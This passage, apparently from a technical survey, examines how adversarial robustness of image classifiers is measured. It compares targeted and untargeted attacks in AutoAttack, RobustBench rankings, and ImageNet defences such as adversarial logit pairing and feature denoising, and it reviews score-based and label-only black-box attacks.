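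The formula needs at least four classes, so it can't test a malware scanner that only chooses between "malicious" and "benign".

### An image fails if any attack succeeds

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. For n images, the score is

(1/n) · Σ min c(a, x), with the minimum taken over the attacks a and the sum over the images x.

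This is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack, and it is lower if different attacks break different images. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same calculation and note that averaging each attack separately can give unhelpful results, such as model A resisting attack X better than model B while B resists attack Y better than A.

The software runs the attacks one after another and passes on only the images that are still correct. In the documentation for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues show a shortened run on 50 CIFAR-10 images with two untargeted attacks:

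1. The model classifies 46 of the 50 clean images correctly, for an accuracy of 92%.
2. APGD on cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, leaving 27.
3. APGD on the untargeted DLR loss attacks those 27 and breaks one more, leaving 26, or 52%.

The model classifies 58% of the same images correctly under an ordinary PGD attack. It scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. This is consistent with the 52%, because a sample of 50 images has a 95% margin of error of about ±14 points.

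Combining attacks matters for some models. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with bilateral adversarial training, kept 59.09% accuracy under the first attack, 33.61% under the second, 31.19% under the third (targeted FAB) and 64.22% under the fourth. Together the attacks reduced its accuracy to 29.35%, so the other three fooled the network on 184 images that targeted FAB had missed.

On 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, targeted APGD alone came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack score. It was also the most reliable component. Across all the deterministic models, accuracy under targeted APGD was always less than 12 points above accuracy under the best attack. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for targeted FAB. In practice, many of the untargeted scores in the literature therefore come from nine targeted runs.

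### Nine targets against five restarts

Croce and Hein compared two versions of APGD on the DLR loss to decide whether AutoAttack should use targets. One was untargeted with five random restarts, and the other targeted nine classes. The targeted version reduced accuracy more in 35 of the 36 cases outside MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the median difference was about 2.8 points and the largest was 12.48 points.

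The table shows some of their results, together with the single run of APGD on cross-entropy that opens AutoAttack.

| Model | Cross-entropy, one run | Untargeted DLR, five restarts | Targeted DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 60.17% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
| CIFAR-10, sensible adversarial learning | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
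| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack can reverse the ranking of two models. The model trained with sensible adversarial learning looks more robust than Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model under untargeted DLR, but its robust accuracy is more than eight percentage points lower under targeted DLR.

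The comparison wasn't equal, however, because nine runs of 100 steps make 900 steps per image, while five restarts make 500. The extra steps probably explain little of the difference on CIFAR-10, where Gowal et al. and Uesato et al. had both found that untargeted attacks gain almost nothing from more restarts. But Croce and Hein did not repeat the test with equal computation, so we can't tell from their figures exactly how much of the improvement comes from the targets.

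On MNIST, the targeted version did worse on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 points, even though it had more steps. Croce and Hein kept it because Square Attack was stronger than both versions on nearly all the MNIST models. AutoAttack's fixed settings are not always enough on MNIST. It left Mądry and colleagues' model with 88.50% robust accuracy, while Gowal and colleagues had already reduced it to 88.21% using ordinary PGD with far more steps.

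On CIFAR-10, the fixed settings are efficient. Uesato and colleagues needed up to 36,000 steps per image of multi-targeted search to reduce their model's accuracy to 56.30%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 56.27% with at most 900 steps.

### Separating the loss from the target

Papers often print a column for each part of AutoAttack. The cross-entropy and targeted DLR columns differ in loss as well as in targeting, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of targets alone. For the neural level sets model, the gap is 38.5 points. About 35 of those points appear when the loss changes from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR, and only about 3 more appear when targets are added.

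For Uesato and colleagues' model, the gap is only 3.9 points because two effects partly cancel. Switching to untargeted DLR weakened the attack by 1.9 points, and adding targets strengthened it by 5.8. This split is approximate, because the number of runs per image also rises across the columns, from one to five to nine. A clean test would keep the loss and the number of steps fixed and change only the target.

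### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models on all 10,000 test images and ImageNet models on 5,000 validation images. It accepts a defence only if the model generally has non-zero gradients, always gives the same output for the same image, and doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude many models on which a standard attack would be unreliable.

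The ranking has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and it sorts the models by the second. These were the leaders in April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ norm, and in May 2026 for the other two rows:

| Ranking | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
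| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The runner-up on ImageNet, another Swin-L, scored 59.56%. The difference of 0.12 points is 6 images out of 5,000, far too few to show that one model is more robust than the other.

RobustBench doesn't list every published model, so the top-ranked model may not be the best one published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, but RobustBench's ImageNet table doesn't include that model.

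### What AutoAttack misses

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, ranked second on RobustBench. It combines the leading model with MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations from the network's internal values. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 73.10% because APGD lowered it further when combined with a technique called BPDA. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces an operation that blocks useful gradients with a smooth approximation.

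MeanSparse shows the same pattern on two other models, one of which is in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the last column.

| Original model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
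| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, an apparent gain of one or two points turned into a loss once the attack accounted for the defence. Another CIFAR-10 entry, built on an existing robust model, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% robust accuracy when evaluators attacked the original model and tested the new one on the resulting images.

More targets would probably not have revealed these problems. For 11 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, RobustBench lists a lower score obtained by adding a separate multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack, but the largest reduction was 0.13 points, or 13 images. On these models, nine short targeted runs had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that a more thorough search of the same kind could find. The large corrections came from attacks that dealt with something unusual in the model.

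### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so it can't show whether a model that leads at 8/255 also leads at 4/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed replacing AutoAttack with a set of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. For each image, their method keeps the smallest change any attack finds. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest change is larger than that budget. If five images need changes of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 brightness levels, accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8.

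Evaluators can also choose how much computation to use. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one query and offer versions with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They built these from scratch by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack was expected to give the largest improvement per query. They used 17 models for this and tested the result on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. The number of queries AutoAttack uses per image depends on how soon it succeeds. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it ranged from 192 on a test model whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to zero to 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

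The procedure could choose between random restarts and runs targeted at any of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with any error counting as a success. At 4,000 queries, it chose no targeted runs for any norm. At 12,000, its choices depended heavily on the norm:

| Norm | Queries for random restarts | Queries for targeted runs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (number of changed values) | 5,000 | 5,200 |
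| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 8,700 | 100 |

The ℓ∞ row is surprising because nine targets clearly beat five restarts in Croce and Hein's experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Scionis and colleagues optimised the whole curve instead of accuracy at one budget, and they used different attacks. They also allowed each targeted run no more queries than the run against the next higher-scoring class. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of targeted runs depends on the rest of the attack.

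AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard budgets for ℓ∞, the norm most papers report. The new method's 12,000-query version matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 test models and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under the ℓ2 norm, the same version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more.

Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences at very small or very large budgets, where many models have similar accuracy. To avoid choosing a budget, the researchers rank models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They acknowledge that a single area can hide cases where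 one model is better against small changes and another against large ones.

Their method can reject a weak model early, because extra queries can only lower its curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the new model will also score lower on the full test with this set of attacks. The new model could still be more robust, because the older model's curve is also only an upper bound on its true robustness. All the attacks in the set need gradients. Without a gradient-free attack like Square Attack, the method may overrate models that mask their gradients.

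### What evaluators should report

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which they used. This advice is in their checklist's section on special cases, which many evaluations don't need. The requirement to state the attacker's goal comes much higher, in the list of flaws that can invalidate an evaluation.

AutoAttack combines targeted and untargeted search, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker can obtain a chosen class. Even its targeted columns count every error, not only those that reach the target. A paper that reports "accuracy under targeted APGD" from AutoAttack should therefore state that the goal was untargeted.

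Under the guidelines, evaluators should also list every attack with its settings, including the number of steps, and plot accuracy against the budget. For a standard AutoAttack result, the name of the attack fixes most of the settings, so a reader needs little beyond the norm, the budget and the test images. For a targeted success rate, the reader also needs to know how the evaluator chose the targets, how many each image received, and whether the rate includes images that the model misclassified before the attack.

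Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically and want evaluators to design attacks for each new defence. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 deterministic models they tested, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. They argued that new defences should at least face a fixed test that needs no tuning, but that this should not replace attacks designed for each defence. MeanSparse shows why both are necessary. The MeanSparse models scored higher than the original models on the fixed test, and only an adapted attack revealed that they were less robust.

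## ImageNet: one model, several robustness figures

In 2018 and 2019, two research groups attacked what appears to be the same ImageNet classifier with the same perturbation budget of 16/255. The group that built the classifier aimed each attack at a random class and reported 42.6% accuracy. The other group counted any misclassification as a success and reported 7.5% accuracy. Random targets were common in ImageNet papers at the time because an untargeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes may only make it confuse two similar dog breeds.

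### The similar-class argument

The argument goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which warns that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The paper limited its later experiments to budgets of 16 brightness levels or fewer, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Later ImageNet papers often kept this limit.

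In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the same three researchers gave another reason for using targeted attacks. They trained a network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, which uses the correct label to compute its single step. The network then classified altered images more accurately than clean ones. A single step away from the correct class is so predictable that a network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. The researchers called this label leaking, and it disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, as with a step towards the least-likely class.

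Label leaking is a weak reason to test with targets, though. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, and the paper suggests avoiding it without a target by replacing the correct label with the model's own top prediction. A least-likely target doesn't always prevent label leaking either. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports networks trained on one-step least-likely attacks that still scored higher under the fast gradient sign method than on clean images. Starting each attack from a random point made those networks much more robust.

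In 2016, targeting a class could also make an attack stronger. At a budget of 16 levels, an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks kept 23.2% accuracy after 20 untargeted steps, but only 1.5% after 20 steps towards the least-likely class. An evaluator who wanted to cause as many errors as possible therefore had a good reason to target a class.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) based advice for evaluators on the similar-class argument, explaining that a German shepherd classified as a Doberman may not be a meaningful error. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They used untargeted attacks on the whole test set for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images,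 each with a random target, and reported both the model's accuracy and how often the attack produced the target class.

This choice was sound because they wanted to show how strong their attacks were. They added that defenders have the harder task of showing robustness to untargeted attacks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applied the advice to a defence. It used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, for both training and testing, and cited Athalye and colleagues as the reason. Kannan and colleagues may have read an early version of Athalye's paper that lacked the remark about defenders, since their own paper dates from March 2018 and the version with the remark from July.

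Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training, the practice of training a network on attacked images. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Alter every image with a targeted PGD attack.
2. Compute the logits of the original and of the altered version.
3. Add the squared difference between the two sets of logits, times a constant, to the usual training loss.

Suppose the toy cat photograph has logits of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.5, and an attack changes them to 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5. The model still predicts "cat", but the penalty is proportional to 1.1² + 0.9² + 1.0² = 3.02. Kannan and colleagues hoped this penalty would teach the network that the two images are alike in more than their label.

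The table shows their white-box results on ImageNet at 16/255. Each figure is the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks produced.

| Training | Accuracy under targeted attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial training, from 2016 | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

The attacks took at most 10 steps, each changing a colour value by at most 2 brightness levels, so no value could move more than 20 levels in total. Because the allowed range is 32 levels wide, a run starting near one edge couldn't reach the other.

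Engstrom and colleagues tested the model that came with the method's official code. Raising the number of steps in the supplied attack from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without a target.

They also objected to the use of targets. They wrote that the advice from Athalye and colleagues applied to people attacking ImageNet classifiers, not to training a defence or showing that one is secure. The objection is correct, but the defence failed even against targeted attacks. Accuracy fell to 0.6% under the kind of attack that Kannan and colleagues claimed to resist, with the same budget, full access to the model and a random target. Dropping the target lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

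The longer search mattered because of the shape of the loss surface. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defended network's surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, and lower close to the original image. Attacks needed more steps to climb it, but they still succeeded. At 16/255, the accuracy of both networks fell to near zero.

The test used the released model, a ResNet, whereas the 27.9% figure came from Kannan and colleagues' Inception v3 network. In private correspondence, they accepted the result but said that their published numbers came from different models, which they had not released. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) makes it less likely that those models were much more robust. It found that adversarial logit pairing did not drastically improve on adversarial training alone. Two related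 methods, one that makes the logits of different clean images similar and one that keeps all logits small, made gradient-based attacks harder without adding actual robustness. The study recommends running PGD with many different settings and many restarts, since the default settings can give misleading results.

### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also used random targets, but they ran much longer attacks. They had noticed that a small change to an image's pixels can cause large, noisy changes in a network's feature maps, the grids of values that its inner layers compute. Their remedy was a block that smooths these maps:

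1. Replace the value at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to positions with similar features.
2. Pass the result through a small trainable layer that mixes the features at each position.
3. Add the outcome to the original map, so that the network doesn't lose useful detail.

Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained it on images that 30 steps of PGD had perturbed towards random classes. They tested it on all 50,000 validation images with perturbations of up to 16/255 and counted every misclassification as an error, even if the predicted class was not the attack's target.

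| Steps in the random-target attack | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The denoising model scored 45.5% after 100 attack steps, and the next 1,900 steps lowered its accuracy by only 2.9 points. With adversarial logit pairing, a longer attack of the same kind removed nearly all of the apparent robustness.

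The advantage of denoising over the plain network is less clear. The denoising model leads by 3.4 points after 2,000 attack steps, but it already leads by 3.0 points on clean images. If the attack rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, the denoising model keeps about 65% of its correct answers and the plain network about 63%.

### The same model without a target

Qin and colleagues attacked the published versions of both networks in 2019. Their results for the denoising model look very different from those of its makers:

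| | Xie and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | All 50,000 | First 1,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| Search | 2,000 steps using the gradient's sign | 200 steps with Adam from each of 20 starting points |
| Accuracy under random-target attack | 42.6% | – |
| Random target reached | – | 38.0% |
| Accuracy under untargeted attack | – | 7.5% |

The choice of images explains little of the 35-point difference between 42.6% and 7.5%. Clean accuracy differs by only 1.5 points, which is about one standard error for a sample of 1,000.

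The two groups also searched differently, and the 20 restarts probably account for some of the gap. But Qin and colleagues used the same optimiser, number of steps and number of restarts for both their attacks. Their untargeted attack left 92.5% of images misclassified, including the 33.2% the model got wrong before the attack, while their targeted attack reached its target on 38%. On at least 54.5% of the images, then, the untargeted attack ended in a wrong class but the targeted attack failed to produce the class it had drawn. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the attacks' different goals.

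The three figures are consistent with each other. They follow the order derived in an earlier section for perfect attacks: 7.5% is below 42.6%, which is below the 62% of images on which the targeted attack missed. The formula from that section, (K − 1)T/U, gives an average of 999 × 0.38/0.925, or about 410, reachable classes per vulnerable image. An attacker with this budget can therefore choose among many wrong classes on a typical image, although a random target still fails more often than it succeeds.

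Xie and colleagues trained their networks only against random targets, but this can't fully explain the low untargeted accuracy. Qin and colleagues also tested a network trained with LLR, which doesn't use targets, and it kept just 6.1% accuracy under the untargeted attack at 16/255.

### Where the denoising advantage went

The ResNet-152 without denoising blocks scored 6.3% in Qin and colleagues' untargeted test, and the targeted attack succeeded on 40.0% of images. The denoising model did better on both measures, but only by 12 images out of 1,000 in the untargeted test and 20 in the targeted one.

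Gowal and colleagues compared the same two networks at 16/255 using multi-targeted search and ordinary PGD, with the same total number of steps for each attack. The denoising model looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two networks looked equally robust under multi-targeted search. On these networks and a third that the group had trained, multi-targeted search was the stronger attack when it covered two or more classes.

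They reason that if the denoising model resists more random targets, each vulnerable image probably has fewer classes that an attack can reach. Ordinary PGD tends to miss errors on such images, so it makes the denoising model look better than the plain one.

Gowal and colleagues note that their finding need not conflict with the original paper. Denoising can reduce the number of wrong classes an attacker can reach from an image without increasing the number of images for which no wrong class is reachable. That gives some protection against targeted attacks but none against untargeted ones.

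### Which classes the errors land in

If the similar-class argument is right, many of the errors that an untargeted test counts are predictions of a class similar to the correct one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes networks predict. They took 19,025 validation images that seven undefended networks all classified correctly, and altered them using targeted attacks on one network at a time. They then ran the altered images through the other networks and recorded the wrong class for each of the 289,244 resulting errors.

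In 71.1% of cases, the wrong class was among the network's top five for the original image. The correct class ranked first, so most errors were to one of the image's four runner-up classes, out of 999 possible wrong classes.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's class hierarchy, which sorts the classes into nested groups, to count how often an error stayed within the original image's group. An error is more likely to stay within a large group by chance, so the last column shows the share expected if errors were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

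| Group | Classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Vehicles | 66 | 56.2% | 6.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The argument holds for dogs, since five out of six errors on canine images led to another canine. But dogs are the most favourable example. Devices form a group of almost the same size, and only a third of the errors on device images led to another device. Swaps between canines made up 15.6% of all errors in the study.

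Errors on dog images can't explain the gap between the denoising model's scores either. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, or about 13% of the validation images. Even if every error on those images were counted as correct, the model's untargeted accuracy would rise from 7.5% to at most about 20.5%, less than half its targeted accuracy of 42.6%.

A class can rank among the model's runners-up without being similar in meaning to the correct class, so landing on a runner-up does not by itself excuse an error. Of the errors on aircraft images, 62.2% landed in the top five and only 15.4% on another aircraft, so at least 46.8% landed on a runner-up from outside the aircraft group. The hierarchy is an imperfect guide to similarity, because ImageNet has a separate "wing" class, and an airliner classified as "wing" counts as an error outside the group.

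These percentages may not carry over to the robust models discussed above. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked undefended networks with a PGD budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual limit. They also recorded errors on networks other than the one under attack. A white-box attack on a robust model could favour different classes. Many of the errors also come from the same images, with an average of about 15 errors per image.

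### Weighting errors by severity

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign, and they recommend taking the class hierarchy into account. The simplest way would be to define a distance between each pair of classes, such as the number of levels one must climb in the hierarchy to find a group containing both, and report the average distance over the errors.

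An average of this kind would understate how severe an error an attacker can cause, because measuring severe errors requires searching for them. An untargeted attack usually stops at the first error it finds, which tends to be a nearby class. If an attacker could make the model label the toy cat photograph either "dog" or "ship", the attack would probably end at "dog" and receive a low severity score.

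A better design counts an attack as successful only if the new class lies outside the group of the correct one. Writing G for that group, the condition is

max z_i > max z_j, with i over all classes outside G and j over all classes in G.

For an image of a German shepherd, G could be the 130 canines, so the attack would succeed if the model predicted any of the other 870 classes. This is an ordinary untargeted attack if G contains only the correct class, and a targeted attack if G contains every class except one. The difference between the two sides can also serve as the loss, so one run takes about as much computation as an untargeted run.

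Random targets are a crude substitute for such a test. They are rarely similar breeds, since a random target for a dog is another canine only 13% of the time. But if the target is "airliner" and the model predicts "teapot", the attack counts as a failure in the targeted success rate, even though the model has made a severe error.

Top-5 accuracy, which many ImageNet papers report, may look like a ready-made measure of severity. It accepts an answer if the correct class is among the model's five highest, so one might expect it to forgive a swap of two breeds. The results in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* suggest otherwise. At a budget of 2 levels, the network trained on one-step attacks had the following accuracy after several steps of each kind:

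| Attack | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Least-likely target | 29.1% | 56.9% |

The two attacks caused about the same number of errors. The untargeted attack looks more harmful when measured by top-5 accuracy, although the researchers had introduced the least-likely target to produce worse mistakes. A likely reason is that the untargeted attack keeps pushing the correct class below many similar classes after the first error, while the targeted attack mainly raises one very different class.

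Any rule that doesn't count confusions between similar classes as errors should also apply to clean accuracy, which otherwise counts confusing two terrier breeds as an error. If the rule applies only under attack, the difference between clean and robust accuracy no longer shows how many correct answers the attack made wrong. Whether to ignore such errors at all depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to study adversarial examples: to stop real attackers, to find a system's worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far models are from human abilities. Confusing two breeds may not matter to the operator of a content filter, but it matters to someone testing whether a model's answers are stable.

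### From random targets at 16/255 to any error at 4/255

Qin and colleagues also trained and tested models at 4/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The table shows results for four of these models, including a version of LLR without one of its two penalty terms.

| Training for 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
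| Adversarial training with denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| LLR, one term only | 71.4% | 41.3% | 1.9% |
| LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The first model misclassified 603 of 1,000 images when any error counted, but the attack reached its target on only 5, so the last column alone might make the model seem almost perfectly secure. By the same formula as before, each vulnerable image has about 8 reachable classes on average, compared with roughly 410 for the denoising model at 16/255. Because the estimate of 8 is based on only five successes, sampling error alone means the average could be anywhere between about 3 and 19.

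The two measures can also rank real models in opposite orders. LLR with one term is 1.6 points (16 images) more accurate than adversarial training under the untargeted attack, but the targeted attack succeeded on 19 images against LLR and only 5 against adversarial training. The difference in targeted successes is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in untargeted accuracy could be.

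These figures may explain why the goal and the budget changed together. At 4/255, attacks almost never reach a random target, so targeted results barely distinguish the models, while untargeted accuracy ranges from 38.9% to 47.0%. At 16/255, untargeted accuracy barely distinguishes the three models that Qin and colleagues tested, ranging from 6.1% to 7.5%, while targeted success rates range from 38.0% to 43.8%.

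Qin and colleagues doubted the larger budget for a different reason, because people can see the changes. When they attacked their own robust model at 16/255 using a photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the track and drew faint shapes on the white background. Both this account and the 2016 description of such changes as slight noise may be accurate, since an undefended network can fail because of a pattern that looks like noise, whereas an attack on a robust one may have to draw recognisable parts of another object. Qin and colleagues based their view on inspecting images and did not test it on human subjects.

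The 42.6% for feature denoising in 2018 and the 47.0% for LLR in 2019 are easy to misread as modest progress on one scale because the budget changed between them. In Qin and colleagues' untargeted tests, networks with denoising blocks, each trained for its own budget, scored 7.5% at 16/255 and 38.9% at 4/255, neither of which could have been predicted from the 42.6%.

The field switched gradually. In February 2019, Athalye, Carlini, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had used or recommended random targets on ImageNet, signed the guidelines that recommend both targeted and untargeted attacks. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues still described training against random targets at 16/255 as usual on ImageNet, although they tested for any misclassification. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used both kinds of attack to evaluate 16 defences on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images.

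In 2020, Croce and Hein tested ImageNet models at 4/255 with AutoAttack, as RobustBench does now. Both evaluations count every error, even when a model mistakes one breed for a similar one.

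## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

An attacker who can only send images to a model and see its outputs can cause an error with relatively few queries, but needs far more to make the model predict a chosen class. On one ImageNet classifier, Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, needed 197 queries on average to cause an error and 4,584 to reach a random target class. An attacker who can't query the model at all has to build the altered image on a different model and hope it also works on the model under attack. Such images often cause an error, but until recently they rarely produced the chosen class.

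### Searching by scores

If the model returns a score for each class, the attacker can make a change and see whether it helped. *Square Attack* (2019) does this by random search:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, using the full perturbation budget.
2. Pick a random square and shift each colour channel inside it up or down.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the loss improved and discard it otherwise.
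4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Other attacks use the scores to estimate the gradient. NES, for example, adds a faint random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong and colleagues averaged over 100 patterns per step, which takes 200 queries, so their limit of 20,000 queries allowed about 100 steps. A white-box attacker gets an exact gradient from one backward pass.

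Either kind of search can be targeted or untargeted, depending on the loss. Untargeted Square Attack uses the margin loss. The targeted version uses cross-entropy towards the target, because the margin between the target and its strongest rival wasted queries. According to the paper, the strongest rival keeps changing, especially among 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. Cross-entropy takes every class into account at once.

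### Ten to 26 times as many queries

*Square Attack* compares five score-based attacks on one undefended ImageNet model, Inception v3, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels). The query limit was 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for attacks with random targets.

| Attack | Any error, mean | Any error, median | Random target, mean | Random target, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
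| Bandits | 957 | 218 | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 95 | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Parsimonious | 722 | 237 | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| DFO-CMA | 630 | 259 | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 24 | 4,584 | 2,859 |

The mean number of queries rises by a factor of 10 to 26, and the median by a factor of 18 to 119. The averages cover only successful attacks, so the lower query limit for untargeted attacks slightly reduces their averages. But untargeted Square Attack failed on only 0.3% of images, and its mean would still have been below 500 if each of those had needed 100,000 queries.

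Three of the five attacks reached the target class on every image, and the least successful, Bandits, did so on 92.5%. On this undefended model, then, targeted and untargeted attacks differed mainly in the number of queries they needed. A tight query limit would turn that into a difference in success rate. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack would have missed its target on more than half of the images, since its median was 2,859 queries.

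The ℓ2 version also failed more often with a target (33.5% of images) than without one (7.1%), even though the targeted attack had six times the query limit.

### Searching by labels alone

If the model returns only its top class, most queries tell the attacker nothing. A change that nearly turns "cat" into "dog" gets the same answer as one that does nothing. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that already has the wanted label and move it towards the original. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) works as follows:

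1. Find a starting image that the model already misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, already assigns to the target class.
2. Search along the line between this image and the original for the point where the label changes.
3. Add many small random changes at that point and note which ones keep the wanted label. Their average gives a direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, then move back towards the original until the label is about to change again.

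Each round should bring the image closer to the original. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can make the starting image simply by blending random noise into the original until the model misclassifies it. Noise is very unlikely to make the model choose a particular class such as "ship", though, so an attack targeting that class starts from a real picture of a ship. Dong and colleagues chose their starting images in much the same way.

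Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much a picture of the target class helps. Their attack starts from the original image, not the picture. It raises each colour value that is higher in the picture and lowers each one that is lower, all by the same amount. The table shows how often this reached a random target class at one or more of 200 shift sizes, for 5,000 images per dataset.

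| Dataset | Direction from an image of another class | Direction from an image of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The advantage grows from less than twofold on CIFAR-10 to almost twentyfold on ImageNet, but even there nine out of ten directions failed. The shifts could also be as large as the whole brightness range. Yuan and colleagues therefore generate many varied directions and test each with a single query before they try to shrink the change.

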